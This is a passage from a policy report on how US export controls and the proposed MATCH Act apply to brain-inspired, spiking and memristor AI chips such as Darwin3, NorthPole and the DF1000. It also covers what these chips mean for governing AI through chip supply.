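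BIS applies the limits to each chip rather than to a whole machine. IBM's rack of 288 NorthPoles has a combined TPP of 480,000, about as much as 30 H100s, but 3A090 covers none of its processors. The entry for computers, 4A090, covers only machines with at least one chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which was the main reason NorthPole produced tokens faster than newer GPUs.

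### Planar chips and the density test

The applicable die area includes only logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding a large, cheap piece of older silicon to the package. The DF1000's stacked DRAM doesn't count either, because it is memory rather than logic.

Darwin3's 22 nm process and the 40 nm process used for Peking University's RRAM are both planar. A chip made entirely on a planar process has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. The most natural reading is that such a chip can't meet a density test and comes under 3A090 only if its TPP reaches 4,800. The density could instead be read as infinite, which would bring in every planar data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, but that reading seems unlikely because BIS wrote the definition around newer transistors.

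The ambiguity makes no difference to the planar chips in these cases, which all have a TPP far below 1,600. SpiNNaker2 has a TPP of about 36. DarwinWafer, the disc of 64 Darwin3 chips, comes closer. BIS's definition of an integrated circuit includes multichip circuits, so the whole disc might count as one. If each of its 64 trillion operations a second were a full multiply-accumulate with a 16-bit weight, its TPP would be 2,048. It would still be outside 3A090 on the natural reading.

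Because of this gap, a company could put a TPP of 4,700 on planar silicon without triggering any density limit, and four such chips would together exceed an H100's score. But nobody is close to making one. NorthPole, a 12 nm FinFET chip nearly as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has a TPP of only 1,670.

### Pulses, currents and the word "digital"

TPP is based on multiplications, but Darwin3 mostly performs additions. A regulator could ignore those additions or treat each one as a multiplication by one. Even if it counted them, using 16-bit weights, one chip's share of DarwinWafer's peak performance would give a TPP of about 32, a fiftieth of the lowest limit.

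It is harder to tell whether the rule covers analog chips. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units", and a crossbar does its arithmetic with currents. A note to the entry lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, so BIS had related designs in mind. But the note gives examples of chips that can meet the definition, and doesn't obviously remove the digital requirement. A memristor chip also has digital circuits that combine partial results, and BIS could count those circuits but not the crossbar.

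It is also unclear which bit length to use. Peking University's cells store three bits each, while its solver's final answers have a precision of up to 24 bits. The same operation would score eight times as high at 24 bits as at three. Three is the better choice for a single multiplication, because the rule uses the bit length of the inputs, not the precision of the final answer.

None of this could bring the present hardware under 3A090. If all of the roughly one million cells on the group's multiplication chip worked at once, each completing one multiply-accumulate every 60 nanoseconds, the chip would do about 17 trillion a second, for a TPP of about 100 at three bits. The formula does not count the digital-equivalent operations that the researchers credit to the solver.

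The rule's wording could matter if someone built a crossbar chip large enough for a language model. At four bits, the chip could do almost 1,200 trillion operations a second before its TPP reached 4,800, even if BIS counted all its analog arithmetic. The DF1000 works at 16 bits, so it would reach the same limit at 300 trillion operations a second.

### The older entries for neural hardware

Two entries on the American list mention neural hardware by name and set no minimum speed. They come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries agree on common lists of sensitive goods, so the same entries appear in British and EU law.

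Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers", along with optical computers and systolic-array computers. It defines neural computers as devices that imitate a neuron or group of neurons, with hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections based on earlier data. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list from 2026, still includes the entry and gives national security as one reason for control.

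Darwin Monkey fits the first half of this definition better than any machine sold for AI today. Its chips simulate neurons and can adjust their weights by local rules, but it is debatable whether they also change the number of connections in the required sense. NorthPole doesn't fit, because a server loads its weights and they stay fixed while it runs. The DF1000 can train a network, but software makes the changes and the hardware doesn't imitate neurons. The Peking University solver uses its memristors to hold the coefficients of equations.

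The other entry, Item 3A001.a.9, is vaguer. It consists of the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no definition of the term. It was already in BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2012), before companies put neural-network accelerators in phones. Read literally, it covers Darwin3, NorthPole and perhaps an H100.

BIS can't be applying the item that broadly. Its national-security controls mean that exporters need a licence for China, so a literal reading would require one for almost every recent phone processor. It would also make 3A090's lower limits largely pointless for China, since a chip below them would need a licence anyway. Under a note in the 2012 text, a chip permanently designed for a specific function in another product takes that product's status. That could help the maker of an earphone chip avoid the control, but not the maker of a general spiking processor.

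This uncertainty matters most for Darwin3. If GlobalFoundries classified it as a neural network integrated circuit, the company would have needed a licence to deliver the finished chips to Hangzhou, even though they use 22 nm planar transistors and have almost no TPP.

### What counts as an advanced-node chip

BIS also defines advanced-node chips, mainly to decide which Chinese factories can receive restricted chipmaking tools. A logic chip is advanced if it is made on a 16/14 nm or smaller process, or if it has non-planar transistors. The second condition covers a 22 nm FinFET chip, which the node limit alone would not. NAND flash memory is advanced if it has 128 layers or more.

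DRAM has a separate test for whether it counts as an advanced-node chip. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) replaced a limit of 18 nm with limits on cell size and density. A month later, BIS (2025) widened the definition to include cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres. A DRAM cell's area is typically six times the square of the half-pitch, so an 18 nm cell covers 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres, which is below that threshold. If the DF1000 uses DRAM of this kind, its memory and its processor are both advanced-node chips.

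A chip outside this definition isn't necessarily "legacy" under other American rules. A separate Commerce Department rule, set out in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, uses that word for planar logic at 28 nm or older, so Darwin3, at 22 nm, is neither advanced nor legacy.

The table puts the four chips through all these tests. It describes how BIS would probably classify each one, wherever it was made.

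| Chip | Process | TPP | Entry 3A090 | Older neural entries | Advanced-node logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin3 | 22 nm planar | about 32 at most | Outside | Uncertain: possibly 3A001.a.9, and 4A004 for a whole machine | No |
| NorthPole | 12 nm FinFET | about 1,670 | Outside (density 2.1) | Uncertain: 3A001.a.9 if read literally | Yes |
| Peking University solver | 40 nm planar | about 100 at most | Outside, though how to count analog arithmetic is uncertain | Probably neither | No |
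| DF1000 | 14 nm FinFET | at least 8,320 | 3A090.a | Makes little difference | Yes |

### Selling a finished chip to China

An American company needs a licence to sell a 3A090.a chip to China. For a 3A090.b chip, it can sometimes notify BIS instead. Chips outside the entry are mostly free of this requirement, but the company may still need a licence depending on the buyer. BIS keeps a list of restricted organisations. A rule extending the restrictions to companies those organisations own is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

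In January 2026 the United States became more willing to approve some chip sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must also meet other conditions, including independent testing in the United States.

An American chip with the DF1000's specifications would qualify for that review, although its bandwidth of 6,400 gigabytes a second is just under the limit. The planned DF2000's TPP of 16,000 would also be low enough, but its bandwidth of 15,000 gigabytes a second would be more than twice the limit. If Dongfang Suanxin delivers it, China will have a domestic chip with faster memory than any the United States would consider selling under this policy.

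TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and the bandwidth condition partly corrects this, but only for chips that use DRAM. NorthPole's cores read their SRAM at 13,000 gigabytes a second, none of which counts toward the condition. A larger SRAM chip could therefore have extremely fast memory and still meet the bandwidth condition.

Where the chips are delivered matters less than it used to. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported guidance that companies headquartered in China need licences even when their data centres are elsewhere. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, also restricts sales to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk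 that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

The rental limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s or 7,200 NorthPoles would reach that total. However, the restriction applies only to data centres using chips listed under 3A090 and related entries, so it would not cover a centre that used only NorthPoles.

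### Having a chip made abroad for a Chinese designer

A foundry receives a chip's layout from its customer and can't easily tell how fast the finished product will be or who will use it. In 2024, TSMC found that chips it had made for another customer matched those in Huawei's AI processors. In January 2025, BIS issued a foundry due-diligence rule that addressed this problem by changing what a foundry has to assume.

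According to the law firm WSGR, foundries and packaging companies have to presume that a logic chip is in 3A090.a if it comes from a "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or if it has non-planar transistors. The chip's actual TPP doesn't matter unless they can overcome the presumption. The original rule gave them three ways to do so:

- The designer has BIS's approval, or counts as authorised because it is based in Taiwan or an allied country and gives the foundry the required information.
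- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the transistor count.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that small designers without approval mostly relied on the transistor count. This test was generous for chips at older FinFET nodes. NorthPole has 22 billion transistors on one of the largest pieces of silicon a factory can print at once, so most single-piece chips at 12 to 16 nm would have been under the limit. A Chinese company could have designed a chip like NorthPole and had it made and packaged abroad without a licence.

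이 reports that, under the November 2026 rule, designers located in China or other listed countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer use either transistor-count test. The list includes the five countries with new licence requirements and is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. These designers can now overcome the presumption only with approval or authorisation from BIS itself. Without it, the foundry needs a licence.

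The rule led TSMC to pause shipments of 16 and 14 nm chips to Chinese designers within days, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026). The article also describes a threat to supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, products that have nothing to do with training language models. The presumption works against disguised AI orders because it doesn't depend on what the customer says about the chip, but this also makes it very broad.

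Designers in friendly countries automatically count as authorised designers until 31 December 2026. BIS (2026) extended this deadline from 13 April. After it passes, they have to apply for BIS's approval to keep using this route.

The rule treats brain-inspired chips made on 22 nm planar processes very differently from those made on older FinFET processes. Zhejiang University could still order a successor to Darwin3 at 22 nm without triggering the presumption, and so could a Chinese memristor company using TSMC's 22 or 40 nm lines. If either moved to 12 nm to shrink its converters or fit more memory, as TetraMem is doing, the foundry would have to treat the new chip as a data-centre AI processor, even if it ran earphones and had a TPP of 50.

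### Making a chip inside China

A limit on chip exports can't stop a Chinese foundry from making a processor for a Chinese company, or a Chinese data centre from installing it, because the chip never crosses a border. The DF1000 is the only one of the four processors that clearly exceeds the thresholds in 3A090, but the export limit affects it least because, according to Dongfang Suanxin, Chinese companies handle every stage of its production.

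On paper, American law covers even this case. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this authority worldwide for advanced computing chips. BIS also regulates transfers within a foreign country. If the factory that makes the DF1000 uses American machines, as Chinese foundries generally do, BIS can claim that it needs a licence to hand over the finished chips.

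It has no practical way to enforce that claim against a foundry and a customer that are both in China, but it has more influence over companies elsewhere. In May 2025, BIS warned that Chinese-designed chips above the 3A090 limits had probably been made in breach of American rules, and that anyone using them risked penalties. The warning named several of Huawei's Ascend processors, and the same reasoning would apply to the DF1000. A cloud company in Malaysia that depends on Nvidia or on American banks might therefore decide not to buy Dongfang Suanxin's chips, but a Chinese cloud company that can't get enough Nvidia processors has much less to lose.

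The same holds for any brain-inspired chip that Chinese factories learn to make, whatever its score. The United States influences production inside China mainly through the machines, spare parts and design software that these factories still buy abroad.

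## Controls on older chipmaking tools and the MATCH Act

The hardware in all five cases can be made without EUV lithography, but it requires other machines that China still buys largely from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Existing controls focus mainly on the machines used to make the most advanced chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend these controls to older lithography machines and to the servicing of those already in China.

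### Where immersion becomes necessary

ASML's formula for the smallest printable feature shows roughly which machine each node needs. The best 193 nm machines that don't use water have a numerical aperture of about 0.93, so they can't print a half-pitch below about 52 nm in one exposure. The limit for immersion machines is about 40 nm. The half-pitches in the table are approximate, because foundries use different dimensions for the same node.

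| Node | Half-pitch of the finest wires | Lithography for the finest layers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 170 nm | 248 nm light, dry | NeuRRAM |
| 65 nm | 100 nm | 193 nm light, dry | TetraMem's MX100 |
| 40 nm | 60 nm | Usually immersion | Peking University's RRAM |
| 28 nm | 45 nm | Immersion, mostly one exposure | TrueNorth |
| 14 nm | 32 nm | Immersion with double patterning | DF1000 |
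| 7 nm | 20 nm | Immersion with more multipatterning, or EUV | Huawei's AI processors |

Immersion becomes necessary between 40 and 28 nm. A dry machine can barely print the wires of a 40 nm chip, and Intel made its 45 nm chips without immersion by patterning the most difficult layer twice. At 28 nm, a single dry exposure can't print the finest wires. Darwin3's 22 nm process is close to the limit of a single immersion exposure, and 14 nm processes are beyond it.

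The same immersion machine can make a 28 nm chip for a car or, with enough repeated exposures, a 7 nm AI processor. A government that wants to allow the car chip but prevent the AI processor has to control the factory as well as the machine.

### The other toolmakers

Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a congressional subcommittee. ASML makes lithography machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make most of the machines that deposit and etch films. KLA, also American, leads in measuring the patterns on a wafer (metrology) and finding defects (inspection). Two other Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, also make lithography machines, but Canon doesn't sell immersion models.

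The market for metrology and inspection machines is concentrated, but McGuire overstates this by giving the five companies all of it. Japan's Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec also make such machines. The companies also depend on one another. ASML buys key parts from Zeiss and Trumpf in Germany, and both ASML and Tokyo Electron use parts that only American companies make. Those American parts give the United States a legal basis for controlling foreign machines.

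### What the present rules allow

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict some tools for all of China and others only for particular factories. The table is based on McGuire's account from November 2025.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| EUV and the most advanced immersion machines | Blocked for all of China | Blocked for all of China |
| Less advanced immersion machines | Blocked for advanced factories | Mostly allowed |
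| Other tools for advanced factories | All blocked | Only certain advanced tools blocked |
| Servicing at advanced factories | Blocked | Largely allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of them | Mostly allowed |

In December 2024, the United States extended its export controls to foreign-made tools that contain any American content or any chip made with American technology. Nearly every modern tool contains such a chip. But the rule exempts 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, where the most important toolmakers are based.

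A Chinese factory that makes only planar logic chips at 28 nm or above doesn't count as advanced. Unless it belongs to a restricted company, it can still buy most deposition, etching and metrology tools from the United States, as well as the less advanced immersion machines from ASML. McGuire reports that Chinese companies bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, or 70 percent of ASML's sales of that type, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

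Some of those machines may be making more advanced chips than their buyers say. McGuire says that SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that the company presents as 28 nm factories are working well below that size. He also cites a congressional investigation into sales to Chinese companies that American toolmakers couldn't supply. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from those companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half.

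### What the MATCH Act would change

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. It would require the US government to seek matching controls from allies and then impose American controls on the companies of any ally that refused.

The MATCH Act has two main versions. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is broader. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and covers fewer factories.

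| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion machines | Blocked for all of China | Blocked for all of China |
| Factories blocked from receiving any tools | Chinese-owned advanced factories; every site of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei; Chinese toolmakers | Advanced factories; restricted sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers |
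| Expiry | None | After five years |

YMTC and CXMT make memory chips, and Hua Hong is a foundry that works mainly at mature nodes. Under the Senate bill, an SMIC or Hua Hong line making 130 nm chips would lose access to the same tools as a 7 nm line. The bill also covers sites belonging to organisations that have joint research agreements with any of these companies. Read literally, this wording could include the laboratories of a university that works with Huawei.

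Both versions define servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Companies would need a licence to do any of this at the listed factories, and the government would normally refuse one. The controls also cover components, and the House version names several that officials must consider, including light sources, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place.

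The Senate bill adds tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that pass through a chip. Stacked memory generally needs these, so the bill would affect both the memory stacking and the lithography of a chip like the DF1000.

Both versions exempt existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies. TSMC's factory in Nanjing, which makes 28 nm chips, could therefore keep buying tools and having them serviced. Chinese designers could still have their 28 nm chips made there, subject to the separate limits on chip exports.

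Officials have to certify within 150 days whether each ally has adopted the controls. If an ally hasn't, the Commerce Department has to write rules covering that ally's companies, but the Senate bill sets no deadline for those rules.

### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. In June, the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a similar text as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, which makes it useful for passing measures that might not get a vote of their own. American Compass says a stronger version is in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill.

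As of early December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might miss this year's defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Congress could take up the act next year, and that the Dutch trade minister was going to Washington to lobby against the act.

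### The case for cutting off older machines

Supporters argue that China can make up for slower chips by producing more of them. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes this argument. It says that these chips cost more and use more energy, but that China's rapid construction of power plants should make the energy use tolerable.

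This argument applies to NorthPole-class chips too, since China would need millions of them and every wafer would need immersion lithography.

McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, thinks controls on tools have already held China back. China was two generations behind the leading logic manufacturers in 2019 and three in 2025, and it couldn't make chips better than 7 nm at scale. He argues that a ban on servicing would probably degrade its existing 7 nm production. Saif Khan, whose 2020 cost model compared older and newer nodes, also supports the MATCH Act. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, he says the bill would close gaps that could undermine the controls in the long term.

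Servicing is probably the most important part of the bill, because a sales ban doesn't affect machines that Chinese factories already own. More than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. An expert quoted by CNAS says ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. CNAS expects the immersion fleet to degrade significantly within a year without it, and some of the experts ChinaTalk cites think the machines would stop working altogether.

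The closest precedent is less dramatic than these forecasts. American companies stopped servicing their tools at advanced Chinese factories after the controls of October 2022, but SMIC's most advanced factory has since expanded and improved its yields. McGuire credits Dutch and Japanese tools and maintenance, which may be right, but the factory must also have kept its American etching, deposition and metrology tools running or replaced them. Lithography machines are harder to maintain and replace, so they could fail sooner. Still, after a year, output seems more likely to be starting to fall than to have stopped.

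### The case against

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company can export. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

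IO+ reports that ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing machines in China, and that the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of its total Chinese sales at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. American toolmakers have already lost much of their business with the restricted factories, which is one reason the bill's supporters call it fair.

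China might retaliate by limiting exports of critical raw materials. IO+ adds that Chinese decrees from 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to follow another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore face penalties in one country for obeying the law of another.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A Chinese factory that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to risk its yields on an untested domestic one, and a ban would remove the option of buying from ASML. Critics cited by IO+ also expect Chinese engineers to take apart and copy the machines they have.

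CNAS replies that China has been trying to replace foreign equipment for over a decade and will continue whatever the United States does. Denying maintenance would also force China to divide its few lithography experts between repairing old machines and developing new ones. A ban would probably reduce China's output in the first few years but give Chinese toolmakers a larger market afterwards, so its value depends on how quickly those companies can improve.

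### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

McGuire told the subcommittee in November 2025 that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nm, which companies first sold in 2004. Lithography is the most likely reason for the limit, because 90 nm is well within the range of dry machines.

Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition. AMEC and Naura make etching machines, Naura and Piotech make deposition machines, and Chinese factories use their products at 28 nm and above. But overall, Chinese companies supplied only 14 percent of their home market and 3.2 percent of the world market in 2023. The share had more than doubled since 2020 and has probably kept growing.

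Many machines made by Chinese toolmakers contain foreign parts. McGuire says the toolmakers have bought components from Japan and other allied countries to replace American ones. Both versions of the MATCH Act would try to stop this by treating every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted site. This somewhat weakens ASML's argument, because the bill would create demand for competing machines but also make them harder to build.

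A Chinese-made immersion machine that works reliably in a factory would change the situation most, because it would allow production at 28 nm and, with multipatterning, well below. According to CNAS, SMIC was testing an immersion machine from the start-up Yuliangsheng in 2025, but lithography machines take years to become commercially viable. ASML's chief executive has said that China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company's most advanced machines, which use EUV. An immersion machine good enough for 28 nm should take less time.

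### Which chips would be affected, and when

Allies would have five to eight months to act under the Senate version and eight to ten under the House version. If machines then took a year to deteriorate, the law would first seriously affect production about one and a half to two years after it passed, or later if the Commerce Department were slow to issue the final rules. Factories could also use the waiting period to stock up on machines and spare parts.

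The DF1000 is the most exposed of the five cases. Its processor and probably its DRAM need multipatterning, and the Senate bill names its two most likely manufacturers, SMIC and CXMT. A disruption at either company would stop production. Cutting off CXMT would also reduce the world's supply of memory during a shortage.

GlobalFoundries makes NorthPole outside China, so the bill wouldn't affect it. A Chinese equivalent would depend on the same FinFET lines as the DF1000's processor but wouldn't need stacked DRAM. It also wouldn't need many lithography machines. A line making 20,000 wafers a month would need about six, assuming that each machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, and that each wafer takes 34 immersion exposures. The exposure count is ASML's figure for a 7 nm chip, so it is a high estimate for 12 or 14 nm.

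Six machines is about 2 percent of the DUV machines thought to be running in China, so a ban on new sales would do little to stop production of NorthPole-class chips, even in the millions. A ban on servicing could do more, but China could keep a few machines running with parts taken from the rest. This would work less well for parts that wear out in every machine, such as laser components, than for parts that rarely fail. NorthPole-class chips would also have to compete with Huawei's processors for time on the machines that still worked.

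The MATCH Act would hardly affect Darwin3. GlobalFoundries could continue to make the chip, because the bill controls tools rather than chips. If Zhejiang University moved production to a Chinese foundry, the foundry would need immersion lithography, but only for a few wafers. About a dozen wafers would supply all 960 chips in Darwin Monkey even if only half the chips on them worked, so a foundry could make enough for several such machines before its equipment deteriorated.

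The bill would do least to stop memristor chips. TSMC makes TetraMem's chips in Taiwan, beyond the bill's reach, and memristor chips made in China could avoid immersion lithography. NeuRRAM worked at 130 nm, and a design from a 40 nm line could move to 65 or 90 nm, though it would use more silicon. If the area grew with the square of the node number, the low estimate for a trillion-weight model would rise from 14 wafers to about 70 at 90 nm. The factory would still need good deposition and etching tools, which are the tools Chinese companies make best.

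## What governance through chip supply would lose and keep

Chip and tool controls work only if governments can find AI hardware, measure it and keep it from particular buyers. Sastry and colleagues argue that they can, because computing power has four properties:

- Detectability: large AI systems need thousands of chips in one place, which is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
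- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- Supply-chain concentration: a few companies dominate several stages of production.

Concentration strengthens the other three properties, and using older factories would weaken it more than any of them. Sastry and colleagues claim concentration only for chips at 7 nm and below. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the whole approach depends on concentration, which could erode as China builds its own advanced factories. Brain-inspired chips could also erode it by making advanced factories less necessary.

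### More factories and smaller orders

If memristor or spiking chips made at 22 to 40 nm could run large models well, governments would have far more factories to watch, because most of the world's chipmaking capacity is at nodes above 16 nm. Much of that capacity is too old or makes memory, but even a small part of it would add a lot to what governments have to watch.

The seven main companies with RRAM processes are based in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the United States and China. A coalition led by the United States could still coordinate six of them, though it would need the agreement of more companies and governments than a policy aimed at TSMC does. The seventh, SMIC, is in China, the country the controls are meant to restrict.

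Excludability would also decline. Losing access to TSMC hurts a designer of advanced chips because no other foundry offers the same process at the same scale. A designer at 40 nm could switch foundries after redoing the layout and paying for new masks.

Orders for AI chips might also be too small to notice. One copy of a trillion-weight model in memristors would take between 14 and 1,300 wafers, so a thousand copies would take between 14,000 and 1.3 million. SMIC's factories together could process 14,000 wafers in about a day and 1.3 million in about three months. Whether an AI order would stand out therefore depends mostly on how much space the converters and other supporting circuits need.

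Shared production lines make the problem harder. Foundries already put RRAM in microcontrollers, so an inspector can't tell from a factory's purchases of memristor materials whether it makes AI chips. Chip size is a better clue. A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 AI chips the size of NorthPole but thousands of microcontrollers, and an inspector could see the difference at a glance. A customer could disguise the order by dividing the design into many small chips, but the links between them would slow the system and use more energy.

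Even today's concentrated supply chain leaves gaps in the records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. With more designers and foundries, more chips would probably go untraced.

### Chips that performance limits may miss

Kashif and colleagues argue that export controls based on computing performance "may entirely miss neuromorphic chips". Such controls rest on the assumption that a chip capable of more operations is more useful for AI. But a spiking chip can finish a task with few operations, so it scores low on a scale designed for GPUs.

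They are right that Darwin3 and Peking University's solver score far below the American limits, and the rule doesn't make clear how to count analog arithmetic. But leaving a chip uncontrolled matters only if the chip can do competitive work, and there is little evidence that either of these can. Darwin Monkey, the computer built from Darwin3 chips, has run a version of a DeepSeek model, but the announcement gave no model size, speed or accuracy. The solver's designers haven't reported running a language model on it.

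NorthPole, the main example, can run language models but isn't a spiking chip. The American limits don't cover it because it performs too few operations for its size. The DF1000 exceeds the main limit, but the United States can't easily stop Chinese companies from making it for Chinese customers. In these cases, where a chip is made weakens the controls more than the type of arithmetic it uses.

Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require makers of chips for devices outside data centres to publish how much energy their chips use to produce one output on a standard test. By their figures, Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules. Loihi 2 is therefore 4,000 to 12,000 times as efficient at this task, although a GPU can run much larger models. The measure would help someone choose a chip for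 a sensor, but an export official could learn very little from it about how much AI work a shipment could do.

### What China's lead in research papers means

If older processes became competitive, skill in designing for them would matter more and access to EUV machines less. Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* (2025) reported that Chinese researchers had published twice as many papers on chip design and manufacture as Americans.

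*The state of global chip research*, the original study from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers | 34% | 15% |
| Share of the most-cited tenth | 50% | 22% |

Each country's share of the most-cited papers is about 1.5 times its share of all papers. A Chinese paper was therefore about as likely as an American one to be among the most cited, with a chance of roughly 15 percent, and China leads because it published more papers. American papers averaged slightly more citations, 17.6 compared with 14.8, according to Asia Times.

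These figures cover all chip research, not just alternatives to conventional chips. The phrase "post-Moore's law" comes from a companion article, ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research*, which identifies 28 large, fast-growing groups of papers with links to chip research. Many concern ways to improve chips without shrinking transistors further, and one concerns neuromorphic computing, but the article doesn't report which countries lead in any of these groups. Neither article establishes that China leads research on brain-inspired chips, though it may well do so.

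Paper counts can show where researchers work and what they study, but not whether a factory can make a chip with a good yield. ETO excludes patents and companies' internal research, although much of the work on chips happens in industry. It also excludes papers without an English title or abstract, so it probably undercounts China's output.

*How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a less favourable picture. It finds that China lags behind the leaders in most areas of chip design and fabrication. Chinese makers of older chips compete more on price than on innovation. Cheap production would still help if a brain-inspired design worked, because a country would need a lot of silicon.

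### Bottlenecks that would remain

Success at older nodes wouldn't free a country from every supplier. Kashif and colleagues describe the supply chain for neuromorphic chips as immature. Production runs are small, designs that mix analog and digital circuits have high upfront costs, and the chips are hard to integrate with conventional tools. Replacing 100,000 H100s with NorthPole-class chips would also take more than 100,000 wafers at an older FinFET node.

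Packaging and memory would remain bottlenecks for some designs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that no company can match TSMC's scale and yield in the packaging that connects AI processors to HBM. NorthPole and the DF1000 need neither that packaging nor HBM, but the DF1000 depends on wafer bonding and a Chinese source of DRAM, both of which have yield problems.

Users would still depend on GPUs for software and training. Sastry and colleagues mention neuromorphic chips only in a footnote, where they write that the chips are mainly useful for inference and probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term. The point about inference fits the brain-inspired chips described here, whose users generally train or adapt their models on conventional processors.

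But inference is a large share of AI computing. Sastry and colleagues cite one estimate that it accounted for 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and another, from Nvidia, that it makes up 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work. If older chips took over inference, a restricted country could reserve its scarce GPUs for training. Controls on GPUs would then have less effect, even though developers would still need GPUs to train models.

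Imported tools are the most general bottleneck, because every chip design needs a factory. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, an older policy brief, finds that the United States and its allies have an advantage at nearly every step of advanced chip production. But their control over lithography is weaker at older nodes, where ASML has competitors and Chinese equipment is probably already good enough for 90 nm chips. So governments would keep considerable influence over 28 nm production, but much less over a memristor chip that worked at 90 or 130 nm.

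### Treaty inspections and the number of factories

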